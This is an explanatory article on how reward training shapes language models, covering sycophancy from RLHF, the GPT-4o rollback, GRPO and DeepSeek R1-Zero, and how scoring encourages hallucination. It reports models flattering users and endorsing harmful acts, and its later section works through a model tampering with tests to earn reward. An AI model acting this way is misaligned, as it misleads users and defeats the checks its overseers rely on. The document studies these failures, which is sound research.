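A higher average reward for agreement doesn't guarantee this result, because the exponential gives extra weight to the highest rewards. The paper includes a counterexample that can be illustrated with numbers. Suppose agreeing responses all score 1, as before, and most corrections score 0, but one in 20 is clear and tactful enough to score 3. Corrections then average 0.15. With β at 1, agreement rises from 30% to 37%. With β at 0.5, it falls to 13%, because the policy gives the excellent correction most of the time. Over-optimisation can also increase agreement if a few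 agreeing responses get unusually high scores.

### Tracing the reward back to the raters

The extra point for agreement comes from the raters' choices. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a difference of 1 point means that 73% of raters chose the agreeing response. For each pair of an agreeing and a correcting response, Shapira and colleagues convert the share of raters who prefer the agreeing one into log-odds, which is the difference in scores that the formula implies. They then average these differences over all pairs. If the average is positive, the reward model gives agreement a higher average score, and a small amount of training will make agreement more common. This holds exactly if the formula can reproduce the raters' choices. If it can't, the raters' bias toward agreement has to be large enough to outweigh the reward model's errors.

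The share of votes that agreement wins doesn't always show whether a reward model will score it higher on average. Suppose 60% of raters prefer the agreeing response in nine pairs out of ten, but the tenth agreeing response is so absurd that only 1% choose it. Agreement wins 54% of the votes overall. The log-odds are 0.41 for each ordinary pair and −4.6 for the absurd one. Their average is slightly negative, so the reward model scores agreement lower on average.

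As with other preferences, a weak KL penalty can turn a modest bias into a large change. In the HH-RLHF comparisons where one response agreed with the user more than the other, raters chose the more agreeable one 59% of the time, which corresponds to a reward difference of about 0.36 points. With β at 0.1, the optimal policy would raise the rate of agreement from 30% to 94%. The 59% includes many claims that deserved agreement, so this example illustrates the formula and isn't an estimate for any chatbot.

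Shapira and colleagues tested public reward models on factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged a right one. For each question they generated 64 responses with instructions to support the user and 64 with instructions to be accurate. The responses meant to support the user got a higher average reward on roughly 30–40% of the questions. The share was similar for three reward models of very different sizes.

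The researchers then split the questions by this result and applied best-of-n selection to another model's responses. Selecting from more samples produced more sycophancy on questions where the reward favoured agreement and, as the theory predicts, less on the others. The same model was also more sycophantic after PPO training than after supervised fine-tuning alone.

The 30–40% figure may be too high or too low, because the two sets of instructions probably changed the style of the responses as well as their content. Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that a reward model may have scored the agreeing responses higher for their encouraging tone, and they didn't control for length. Some questions also had no false belief to correct, such as one in which the user asks for the model's favourite colour and suggests blue.

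### A penalty for agreement

Shapira and colleagues also propose a correction. It subtracts a penalty λ from the reward of any response that agrees with a false belief, where

λ = max(0, β log(m₁/m₀))

In the example with the 1-point difference, λ is 1 for every value of β. This cancels the advantage of agreement, so the model still agrees 30% of the time. Of all the policies that don't increase sycophancy, the resulting policy is the closest in KL divergence to the ordinary result of RLHF, so it should keep as much as possible of what the model learned from the ratings.

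The guarantee is mathematical, and the researchers haven't trained a model this way. They cite Papadatos and Freedman (2024), who subtracted a measure of agreement from the reward and got less sycophancy with best-of-n selection, but who didn't claim that their method made the smallest possible change. The penalty also needs a program that can detect agreement with a false belief. This is difficult because users often only imply their beliefs, and a neutral reply is hard to distinguish from soft agreement. A policy trained against an unreliable detector may learn to flatter in ways that the detector misses.

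### Base models agree too

Ratings are probably not the only cause of sycophancy, since models show it before anyone rates them. Ordinary text contains plenty of people agreeing with each other, and a model that continues documents will imitate them. *Not Just RLHF* (2026), a paper on sycophancy among groups of models, makes the same point in its title. Sharma and colleagues found sycophancy in Claude 2 before reinforcement learning began, and concluded that pretraining and supervised fine-tuning probably contributed.

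This is a good objection to the claim that ratings create sycophancy, but the covariance result doesn't depend on that claim. It starts from the earlier rate of agreement. In the example, 30 percentage points came from earlier training, and the ratings added 24 or 46 more, depending on β.

The objection also overlooks that ratings could have reduced sycophancy. Sharma and colleagues argue that a reward model which strongly discouraged sycophancy should have removed it during reinforcement learning. Instead, Claude 2 became more likely to tailor its feedback to users and repeat their mistakes as it was trained. But the effect depended on the method. When the researchers used the same reward model to select the best of up to 32 responses from an earlier model, that model repeated users' mistakes less often and was less swayed by their suggested answers. When they also added a request for truthfulness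 to the start of each conversation the reward model scored, the selected responses were consistently less sycophantic. The reward model had evidently learned something about truthfulness that its ordinary scores didn't fully reflect.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Shapira and colleagues suspect that ratings are most biased when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the response. An independent rater may favour agreement out of politeness, but a user who holds the mistaken belief may also think the agreeing response is right. Chatbot Arena's voters rate answers to their own prompts and strongly prefer agreement, which is consistent with this conjecture, although the three datasets differ in other ways too.

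In spring 2025 OpenAI used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users as an additional reward in an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published a week after the release, reports that the new version flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

ChatGPT's reinforcement learning combines rewards, including ones for correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the response. The April update changed how OpenAI used feedback, memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately, but the company believes that together they weakened the influence of the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

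Giving more weight to thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings can make training favour flattery, even if the main reward doesn't change. Suppose the main reward scores a frank response 1 point above a flattering one, and the reward based on thumbs ratings scores the flattering one 2 points higher. If the main reward has a weight of 80% and the thumbs reward 20%, the frank response leads by 0.4 points. If the weights are 60% and 40%, the flattering response leads by 0.2 points, and training starts to reinforce it.

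OpenAI's tests before release didn't detect the problem. Automated tests of the model's behaviour generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. But the measures in that user trial included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and side-by-side preferences, so the trial shared the weakness of the new reward, because a model trained to earn users' approval is likely to score well on such measures.

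Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model felt slightly off, and others worried about its change in tone. None of the tests required before release measured sycophancy, although the company had been discussing the risk for some time. Managers chose to rely on the positive numbers over the testers' impressions and released the model.

The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong. Late that night the company reduced much of the harm by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

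OpenAI concedes that it was wrong to release the update and that it should have paid more attention to the testers. Its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says the company focused too much on short-term feedback. Its longer account is more cautious about the causes. There, OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment and says that each change may have played a part and that the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings likely amplified the shift. It adds that users' stored memories sometimes made sycophancy worse, but that there was no evidence of a broad effect. OpenAI didn't publish the weights of the different rewards or the results of retraining the model without the thumbs ratings. The case is therefore strong evidence that a release process based on approval can miss sycophancy, but weaker evidence about how much of it the ratings caused.

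### How sycophancy affects users

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, March 2026) found little sign that people who received flattery later regretted it. If they had, their ratings might eventually have corrected the problem. The study looked at personal advice, where there is often no fact to check, and counted how often a model explicitly endorsed what the user had done or planned to do.

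Researchers tested 11 models, including GPT-4o and versions of Claude, Gemini and Llama. Across everyday requests for advice and more troubling ones, the models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. The researchers also chose 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The community had judged all of these posters to be at fault, but the models sided with them in 51% of cases. In a third test, users described harmful or dishonest acts, such as adding a former supervisor's signature to their work, and the models endorsed 47% of them.

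The Decoder, a news site, describes a case in which someone had hung rubbish on a tree because a park had no bins. The top reply on Reddit explained that the park expected visitors to take their rubbish home. GPT-4o blamed the park and told the user that their intention to clean up was commendable. Some of this behaviour on moral questions may reflect inconsistency more than any settled view. *When the market asks no price* cites a test called ELEPHANT, in which models took both sides of the same moral conflict in 48% of cases, depending on who was asking.

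Reddit is an imperfect standard, since its users have their own norms and can be harsh. But the models' replies also changed what people thought. In three experiments, 2,405 participants in the United States received either a sycophantic reply or one that agreed with the Reddit community's verdict. Two experiments used written scenarios. In the third, participants discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot over eight rounds.

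| Experiment | Feeling "in the right" | Willingness to make amends |
|---|---|---|
| Scenarios, varying the tone | +62% | −28% |
| Scenarios, varying the stated source | +43% | −21% |
| Live chat about a real conflict | +25% | −10% |

The figures compare people who received sycophantic replies with people who received critical ones, so part of the difference may come from critical replies that made people doubt themselves. The experiments also measured participants' intentions just after one conversation, and people who intend to apologise often don't. The effect was smallest in the live chat, which was closest to ordinary use.

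These results did not differ significantly between replies with a warm, human-like tone and replies with a neutral one. It also did not matter whether the researchers said that the reply came from a person or an AI. Making chatbots sound less friendly or reminding users that they are talking to a machine would therefore not be enough.

Participants trusted the sycophantic models more and were more willing to use them again. In the preprint, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) had reported that people also rated sycophantic responses about 9% higher in quality in both experiments they had run by then. An exploratory analysis found that these responses mentioned the other person in the conflict less often, which may be partly why they made users feel more justified. A reward model trained on such quality ratings would learn to favour responses that leave the other person out.

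### Chatbots since GPT-5

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to discourage sycophancy by changing its training and system prompts, to give long-term satisfaction more weight, and to test for sycophancy before each release. It also said problems with a model's personality could now block a release even if user trials went well.

More recent models are still sycophantic, but to very different degrees. For their latest measurements, Bhattacharjee and colleagues wrote 3,298 messages from fictional users, each designed to invite agreement that the facts didn't justify, and gave them to 14 models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok-4 and Claude 4.6 Opus. The rate of inappropriate agreement ranged from 0.18% to 47.88%, with some of the Claude models close to zero. Across all the models, it averaged 34.2% when the user seemed closed to disagreement and 14.0% when the user seemed open to it.

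Placing a one-paragraph profile of the user just before the message raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 7 percentage points. The rise occurred in all 14 models, from 0.3 points in Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 in GPT-4o Mini. Someone else's profile made little difference, and a long run of unrelated science and maths questions slightly reduced agreement. OpenAI had suspected that memory contributed to the GPT-4o case, and these results make that more plausible. But the profiles were synthetic and much tidier than the information a real chatbot stores, so the size of the effect in daily use is unknown.

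Replacing human raters with a model judge doesn't necessarily reduce sycophancy. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked Claude to write grading rubrics for values such as supportiveness and social harmony. The prompt didn't mention sycophancy, but the rubric for social harmony rewarded responses that avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong. They then trained a small Llama model with rubrics for 20 such values, and trained it again with rubrics that favoured the opposite of each value. After 1,000 steps, the rate of inappropriate agreement averaged 39.9% with the original rubrics and 36.9% with the opposite ones. With a neutral judge, it was 37.9%. The researchers had picked values that were likely to cause problems, and values picked at random raised the rate in some cases and lowered it in others. The study therefore shows that written criteria can reward flattery,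 but gives little evidence of how often they do.

Reasoning models can be expected to flatter less, at least about facts, for two reasons. An automatic check gives no reward for agreeing with a user's wrong answer to a maths problem. A model that has worked out the answer should also be more certain of it, and because of the factor p(1 − p), a reward for agreement changes the model less when it is certain. Neither reason applies when a user asks whether to apologise to a friend, because a program can't check the answer and further reasoning won't settle it.

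The available comparisons don't show how much reasoning helps. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok-4, which are reasoning models, agreed more when they had a profile of the user, as the others did. The 14 models also differ in size, developer and post-training, so the gaps between them could have many causes. A fairer test would give one model the same messages with reasoning on and off, and would include requests for personal advice as well as questions with known answers.

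## 2024 to early 2025: reasoning models rewarded for answers that can be checked

For some questions, a program can score an answer without anyone having to judge it. Lambert's *Lecture 5* uses the example of the sum of all prime numbers below 20, which is 77. A short program can find the final number in a response and give a reward of 1 if it is 77 and 0 if it isn't. If the request is for a function that returns Fibonacci numbers, the program can run the function and check whether the tenth number is 55. An explanation of opportunity cost can't be checked this way, because someone has to judge how clear and complete it is.

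A verifiable reward does not depend on tone, length or whether the response agrees with the user. From late 2024, developers used such rewards on a large scale to train reasoning models.

### Why developers turned to automatic checks

When a policy trains for too long against a reward model, it starts to exploit the reward model's mistakes. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, gave this as a reason for not using reward models on reasoning tasks. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) adds that retraining a reward model takes a lot of computation and complicates the process.

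DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, which learned only from automatic checks, for 10,400 steps. In training its main model, R1, it used predicted preferences only in the last 400 steps, because longer training on them could lead to reward hacking.

Automatic checks also require little human labour. R1-Zero's training run produced about 5.3 million responses, at 512 per step, and programs graded them all. InstructGPT's human raters had ranked responses to about 33,000 prompts.

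Setting up the checks can still take work. For 7,655 competition programming problems, DeepSeek had no access to the original tests, so an earlier DeepSeek model wrote programs that generated new ones. The researchers used correct solutions to filter out invalid tests, then kept the tests that exposed faults in wrong solutions.

Checking an answer against a known correct one is as accurate after 10,000 training steps as after one. This reduces the need for the KL penalty, which keeps the policy near its starting point, and many developers of reasoning models dropped it. DeepSeek kept a very weak penalty for R1-Zero (a β of 0.001) and replaced the reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps, so the model could gradually move far from where it started. According to Lambert, the penalty has begun to return in training for long tasks with tools, where it helps keep training stable.

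The main limitation is the range of questions. Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models* cites a researcher who considers people's reading preferences an imperfect target for reinforcement learning because they are subjective, whereas maths and code have answers that a program can verify. Even in maths, DeepSeek left out proofs because it is difficult to determine whether they are correct. Its reasoning questions included 26,000 in maths, 22,000 multiple-choice questions in science, 17,000 programming problems and 15,000 logic puzzles. (A check can also reward a response for the wrong reason, such as a lucky guess.)

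### o1, Tülu 3 and R1

Researchers used checkable answers to train models before reasoning models made the idea famous. In 2022 and 2023, methods called STaR and TRICE used known answers to encourage useful chains of thought. *Reasoning Training & Inference-Time Scaling*, a chapter of Lambert's textbook *The RLHF Book*, says that such methods had less impact because some didn't scale up as far as later ones, and others improved maths or programming at the expense of the model's other abilities.

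In September 2024, OpenAI released a preview of o1, the first reasoning model to reach a wide audience. OpenAI didn't publish enough detail for others to reproduce its training. The model wrote a long chain of thought before each answer, so OpenAI could improve results by spending more computation on each answer as well as on training. Training on human ratings had also made responses longer, but the RLHF Book describes the resulting gains in preference as marginal. In reasoning models, longer responses are associated with much better performance.

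In November 2024, Lambert and others published the recipe for Tülu 3, which gave the method its usual name, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). They had first planned to call it reinforcement learning with ground truth rewards, a name that suited maths problems with one known answer but not programming tasks, where many different programs can pass the same tests. They trained Tülu 3 with PPO, rewarding responses with correct answers. The main advance on earlier work was that the model kept its performance on a broad range of other tests.

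DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, and Lambert calls it a surprisingly fast replication of o1. Kimi 1.5, another Chinese reasoning model, came out the same day. Unlike OpenAI, DeepSeek published its model's weights and a description of its training. In February, the Open-Reasoner-Zero project released code and data for training a base model in a similar way.

### How GRPO scores a group of attempts

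DeepSeek trained R1-Zero and R1 with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which needs less memory and computation than PPO, whose value function is usually about as large as the policy. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a longer version of the *Nature* paper, adds that predicting the final reward partway through a response is especially difficult for reasoning models, because they may later revise or contradict what they have written.

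GRPO has no value function. It samples a group of responses to the same question and compares each reward with the group's average:

A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / std(r)

Here r_i is the reward for attempt i. A_i, called the advantage, replaces R − b in the simple update described earlier. The standard deviation, std, measures how much the rewards in the group vary.

Suppose the policy makes eight attempts at a problem and two are correct. The rewards are two 1s and six 0s, so their mean is 0.25 and their standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or 0.433. Each correct attempt gets (1 − 0.25)/0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.25)/0.433 = −0.58. The training program then makes the two correct attempts more likely and the six wrong ones less likely. The advantages change with the number of correct attempts:

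| Correct attempts out of 8 | Advantage of each correct attempt | Advantage of each wrong attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

Training strongly reinforces a rare success and strongly discourages a rare failure. If all eight attempts at a problem are right or all are wrong, the rewards don't change the policy. Many developers therefore test the starting model on each problem and keep only the problems it solves 20–80% of the time. The developers of Olmo 3, an open model, also discard groups in which every attempt has the same result and replace them with other groups to fill the batch.

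Dividing by each group's standard deviation gives extra influence to problems the model nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong. Some developers divide by the whole batch's standard deviation instead, so that a few such problems don't dominate.

GRPO keeps PPO's limit on how far each batch can change the policy, but puts the KL penalty directly into the objective. This avoids a problem with PPO, which usually subtracts a penalty from the reward at every token. These penalties add up, so they may discourage long responses.

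DeepSeek compared PPO and GRPO on a maths test, using a model with 16 billion weights. PPO did considerably worse with its usual settings, but it did nearly as well as GRPO after the researchers adjusted the one setting that controls how much it relies on the value function's estimates. Open-Reasoner-Zero used PPO with the same adjustment. GRPO therefore needs less computation and tuning, but other algorithms can also train reasoning models.

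### Every token shares the score

An attempt's advantage applies to all its tokens. Suppose two of the eight attempts at the question about prime numbers below 20 are correct. One adds the primes correctly from the start. The other counts 1 as a prime and reaches 78, then writes "Wait, 1 isn't prime" and corrects the total to 77. Of the six wrong attempts, three also count 1 as a prime and answer 78, and the other three make different mistakes.

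The slip appears in one correct attempt and three wrong ones, so it gets an advantage of +1.73 once and −0.58 three times, which add up to zero. The correction appears only in a correct attempt and gets +1.73. The policy becomes more likely to recheck its work, although the reward has no term for rechecking. This calculation is rough because the effect on the weights also depends on the surrounding text.

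Training can also reinforce habits that don't help the model reach the answer. If the attempt with the correction had switched from English to Chinese halfway through, the switch would also have received +1.73. Every token of a long detour would receive the same score, as long as the final answer was 77.

Some versions of the algorithm also treat long and short attempts differently. If the program averages over the tokens within each attempt, a wrong attempt of 2,000 tokens gets half as much penalty per token as one of 1,000. Lambert notes that averaging over all the tokens in a batch removes this bias.

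### What grew in R1-Zero

R1-Zero is useful for studying verifiable rewards because its post-training included no human ratings or example solutions. DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning directly to DeepSeek-V3-Base, its base model with 671 billion weights. The researchers suspected that imitating people's solutions would limit what the model tried, partly because written solutions often leave out the author's checks and second thoughts.

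A standard prompt instructed the model to write its reasoning and then its answer, with markers around each. The reward had two equally weighted parts, one for a correct answer and one for using the reasoning markers properly. Each training step used 32 questions, with 16 attempts at each. Neither the prompt nor the reward specified how long the reasoning should be or what methods the model should use.

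R1-Zero's average score on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a difficult competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the most common answer from 16 attempts raised it to 86.7%. Both higher scores are well above the average for the people who took the competition.

The responses also grew longer throughout training, until the model was spending hundreds or thousands of tokens on a problem. Guo and colleagues attribute this growth to the model's own adaptation, not outside intervention. But they also report that doubling the maximum length at step 8,200, from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens, made both length and accuracy jump. The limit therefore affected how long the model's working could become, though the reward for correct answers was what made longer working worthwhile.

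The model also rechecked its work and tried alternative methods more often. At one point in training, it suddenly began using the word "wait" much more. Midway through an algebra problem, one version of the model wrote "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here" and went back to the beginning. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* reports that DeepSeek toned down its human-like descriptions of the model after peer review. The published paper still calls this episode an "aha moment" for the researchers as well.

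The phrases may have come from pretraining. DeepSeek says it didn't deliberately add text written by other models, but some of the web pages it collected contained many answers from OpenAI's models. The base model had also been trained on a lot of mathematical reasoning. R1-Zero therefore shows that rewarding correct answers can make rechecking common, but it doesn't show that rechecking originated in that training.

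### What the correctness reward left out

R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. The base model had learned mostly from text in these two languages, and the check covered only the answer and the markers. After its reasoning, the model typically gave only the final answer. A correct number earned the full reward for accuracy, so explaining it to the user would not have increased the reward.

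It was also much weaker at following instructions and at open-ended requests. Some of DeepSeek's other results help to separate the effects of example responses from those of automatic checks. To make R1, the researchers first fine-tuned the same base model on thousands of examples with readable, conversational reasoning. They then used reinforcement learning on questions that a program could check. The table compares these two stages with R1-Zero:

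| Test | R1-Zero | After examples | After examples and automatic checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition maths (AIME 2024) | 77.9% | 59.0% | 74.0% |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 50.0% | 57.5% | 63.5% |
| Following precise instructions (IF-Eval) | 46.6% | 71.7% | 72.0% |
| Preferred response (Arena-Hard) | 53.6% | 77.0% | 73.2% |
| Preferred response (AlpacaEval 2.0) | 24.7% | 50.1% | 55.8% |

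Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval use a language model to choose between responses. Adding the automatic checks raised the AIME score by 15 percentage points. It hardly changed how well the model followed instructions, and one preference score went up while the other went down. A correctness reward made the model better at the tasks it checked, with little effect on whether its other responses were the kind that people want. (DeepSeek later added preference rewards to R1's training, and both preference scores then rose considerably.)

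During the reinforcement learning for R1, DeepSeek also rewarded the model for the share of words in its reasoning that were in the intended language. This made the reasoning easier to read, which users prefer, but slightly reduced the model's accuracy, even on questions with a single right answer.

The results give mixed support to DeepSeek's suspicion that human examples hold a model back. The finished R1 scored 79.8% on AIME, slightly more than R1-Zero, but on a Chinese olympiad R1-Zero scored 88.1% and R1 78.8%. The two models' training differed in too many stages for these scores to isolate the effect of the examples.

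### Did the training create new abilities?

R1-Zero's AIME score rose by 62 percentage points, but researchers disagree about whether training like this gives a model new abilities or makes it use existing ones more reliably. Guo and colleagues at DeepSeek hoped that unrestricted reinforcement learning would produce new reasoning capabilities. But their paper, *DeepSeek-R1*, also explains that the base model could already produce plausible solutions, and that reinforcement learning could pick out and strengthen the good ones.

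Much of the dispute concerns pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem is correct. If n attempts contain c correct ones, researchers estimate it as

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n, so the fraction is the chance of choosing only wrong ones. In the example with two correct attempts out of eight, pass@1 is 25% and pass@4 is 1 − 15/70, or 79%.

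Yue and others (2025) compared models before and after training with verifiable rewards. According to Clay and colleagues, the trained models did better when given few attempts at each problem, but the base models caught up as the number of attempts increased. Yue and others concluded that the training mainly makes models more efficient at finding solutions they could already find.

As an invented example of how this can happen, suppose a base model has a 5% chance per attempt of solving each of 80 problems out of 100, and no chance on the rest. After training, it has a 90% chance on 60 of those 80 problems but no longer solves the other 20 of the 80.

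| Attempts per problem | Problems solved by the base model | Problems solved by the trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 54 |
| 10 | 32 | 60 |
| 27 | 60 | 60 |
| 100 | 80 | 60 |

The trained model is far more useful to someone who asks once, but the base model solves more problems when each model gets 100 attempts per problem. After training, the model solves most problems more reliably but no longer finds the rarer solutions to others.

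This test is good evidence that the base model could often already produce the trained model's solutions, but weaker evidence that training adds nothing. An average over many problems can hide a few that only the trained model solves. Many attempts also give a model more chances to reach the right number through bad reasoning. And failing every attempt doesn't prove that a model can't solve a problem. A model with a 0.3% chance of success on each attempt would still fail 1,024 times in a row about 5% of the time.

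One possible reply is that new abilities take longer training runs, because rare responses must become common before training can build on them. R1-Zero was still improving after more than 8,000 steps. However, its late jump also depended on the higher length limit, and its average score doesn't show which problems the base model could never have solved.

### Rewards that had nothing to do with the answer

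Shao and others (2025) found that random or even incorrect rewards could improve the maths scores of Alibaba's Qwen models, though other model families responded differently. The training also made one Qwen model, Qwen2.5-Math, reason in code more often. If a random reward helps, the improvement can't come from information about which answers are correct.

Clay and colleagues tested whether the choice of prompts could explain this. They gave random rewards between 0 and 1 to Qwen2.5-Math-7B and to versions of Olmo 3. With 100 maths prompts, the Qwen model improved at maths. With 10,000 prompts from varied conversations, it barely improved on one maths test and got worse on another.

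Random rewards didn't help Olmo 3, either on maths prompts or on a broad set of prompts. After a version that had already had supervised fine-tuning was trained with random rewards on only 100 maths prompts, its score on a test of school maths fell from 86% to about 32%. Its scores for general knowledge and following instructions dropped by only two or three points. Random rewards on the broad set of prompts damaged its abilities more generally.

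Clay and colleagues think that a model's most common responses get rewarded by chance more often because the model samples them more often. On a narrow set of maths problems, this could strengthen good habits in Qwen and bad ones in Olmo. But the explanation seems incomplete, because an algorithm that subtracts the average reward will also penalise common responses by chance. The RLHF Book mentions another possible cause, which is that the limit PPO and GRPO place on each change to the model can produce a misleading signal when the rewards are imperfect.

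These experiments show that a higher maths score alone doesn't prove that a correctness reward taught the model something, especially for Qwen models. Researchers can check by training the same model with random rewards. Random rewards made Olmo 3 worse, so the experiments don't show that correct rewards are useless.

### Partial credit for difficult problems

In their 2026 experiments, Clay and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on a single problem from the 2025 AIME. The problem is to count the pairs of whole numbers between −100 and 100 that satisfy 12x² − xy − 6y² = 0. The expression factors into (3x + 2y)(4x − 3y), which gives sets of 67 and 51 pairs that share one pair, so the answer is 117. The researchers either rewarded only the correct answer or gave extra credit for up to five correct steps, which a language model graded.

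They also prepared two altered versions of the model. They had trained one to give the correct answer more often, and the other to avoid it. The table shows the success rate in 128 attempts:

| Reward | Trained towards the answer | Original model | Trained away from the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 26.6% | 3.9% | 0% |
| Correct answer only | 85.9% | 10.2% | 0% |
| Credit for correct steps | 86.7% | 92.2% | 0% |

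When it was rewarded for individual steps, the original model combined pieces of reasoning into valid solutions that differed from the one the researchers had used to train the altered version. Clay and colleagues conclude that the limit others had observed comes from rewarding only complete success.

The original model's success is strong evidence that partial credit helps, but weaker evidence that the model gained a new ability, because it already solved the problem about 4% of the time. The version that started at 0% learned to complete more of the steps but never reached the correct answer. The experiment covered only one problem, so it doesn't show that the model became better at problems it hadn't practised. The researchers also needed to know the problem's solution to reward the steps.

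Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a new ability. A language model gives almost every possible text some tiny probability, so training could hardly ever add an ability if any probability at all meant the model already had it. A rise from 15.6% to 77.9% on AIME is a large gain in ability if an ability has to work reliably enough for someone to use it.

Lambert still lists the dispute as an open question in his 2026 lecture. He says training for reasoning apparently became practical only with base models from about 2024 onwards, which suggests the models needed a certain level of ability first. He also cites results from Xiaomi's MiMo models, where the share of maths and code in the earlier training text limited how much reinforcement learning could achieve.

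## 2025 and 2026: what rewards for correct answers reinforce besides correctness

A program that only checks whether a response ends in the number 77 gives the same reward for careful addition, a lucky guess and an answer copied from the marking key. Training strengthens whichever of these methods the model uses. Rewarding correct answers can therefore encourage guessing, cheating and reasoning that has little to do with the answer, unless something else discourages them.

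How much rewards for correct answers reinforce guessing or copying depends on the task. A random guess is right a quarter of the time on a question with four options, but almost never when the answer is a six-digit number. A model can copy from the answer key only if it has access to it.

Suppose a model attempts a programming task many times. In 60% of attempts it writes an honest solution, which passes the tests half the time. In 35% it gives up, and in 5% it tampers with the tests, which always works. The average reward is 0.35. Honest attempts beat that average by 0.15 and tampering beats it by 0.65, so both become more common, but tampering grows faster in proportion. Once the average reward passes 0.5, honest attempts become less common. They can recover only if the model gets better at the task. If its honest solutions eventually pass every time, tampering no longer has an advantage.

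### Why base models invent facts

After pretraining, a model already gives some of the false answers that a reward might strengthen. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn. Researchers call such plausible falsehoods hallucinations.

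Models rarely misspell words, because spelling follows patterns that they can learn, but birthdays follow no such patterns. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a summary for general readers, illustrates the difference with photographs of pets. An algorithm can learn to tell cats from dogs, but no algorithm can work out a pet's birthday from its photograph.

Kalai and colleagues make this precise by comparing writing with a true-or-false test. Half the statements in the test are true ones from the training text and half are random false ones. Any language model can take the test if we count a statement as "true" whenever the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of plausible false statements. The researchers prove that

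error rate when writing ≥ 2 × (error rate on the test) − |V|/|E| − δ

|V| is the number of valid statements. The last term, δ, is the gap between the total probability that the model gives to the statements it counts as true and the share of real text that those statements make up.

Suppose a model has no information about a person's birthday and gives each of the 365 days the same probability. There are 364 false dates, so the threshold is 1/364. Each date's probability, 1/365, is just below that, so the model marks every statement false. It is wrong about the true statements, which make up half the test, so its error rate is 50%. The formula then gives a minimum error rate of 99.7% for the dates the model writes, which agrees with the actual rate of 364/365.

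The model could avoid these errors by always writing "I don't know", but this would make it bad at predicting text, since pages that mention a birthday usually give a date. Pretraining also keeps δ small. If a model consistently gave too much or too little probability to the statements above the threshold, adjusting them would improve its predictions, and training tends to find such improvements. A base model is therefore usually well calibrated, so answers it gives a 70% probability are right about 70% of the time. The base version of GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, and reinforcement learning made it less so.

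Kalai and colleagues also estimate how often a base model will invent facts of this kind. They use Alan Turing's finding that the share of items appearing exactly once in a sample indicates how likely the next item is to be new. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, minus a margin that shrinks as the amount of data grows. The margin is about 12 percentage points for a million examples and 1.5 for 100 million.

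These results assume error-free training text, so error rates with real text are probably higher. Other mistakes have different causes. DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials when asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", while the reasoning model R1 spelled out the word and correctly counted one. Working through a question can fix a counting error like this, but it can't recover a birthday that the model never learned.

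### How scoring encourages guesses

Post-training could teach a model to admit when it doesn't know, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual way of scoring tests rewards guessing instead. Suppose a model is 20% sure of an answer, and a correct answer earns 1 point while anything else earns 0. A guess earns 0.2 points on average and "I don't know" earns nothing, so guessing is always better. If a wrong answer loses 1 point, the guess averages 0.2 − 0.8, or −0.6 points, and the model scores higher by saying "I don't know".

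The penalty can be set so that guessing pays only above a chosen level of confidence, t. With a penalty of t/(1 − t) for each wrong answer, a model that is right with probability p can expect

p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t)

This is positive exactly when p is greater than t. A penalty of 1 point corresponds to a threshold of 50%, and a penalty of 9 points to 90%.

Few tests do anything like this. Kalai and colleagues looked at ten popular ones and found that nine mark each answer right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model as the grader, whose instructions may lead it to score "I don't know" below a fair answer that contains invented facts.

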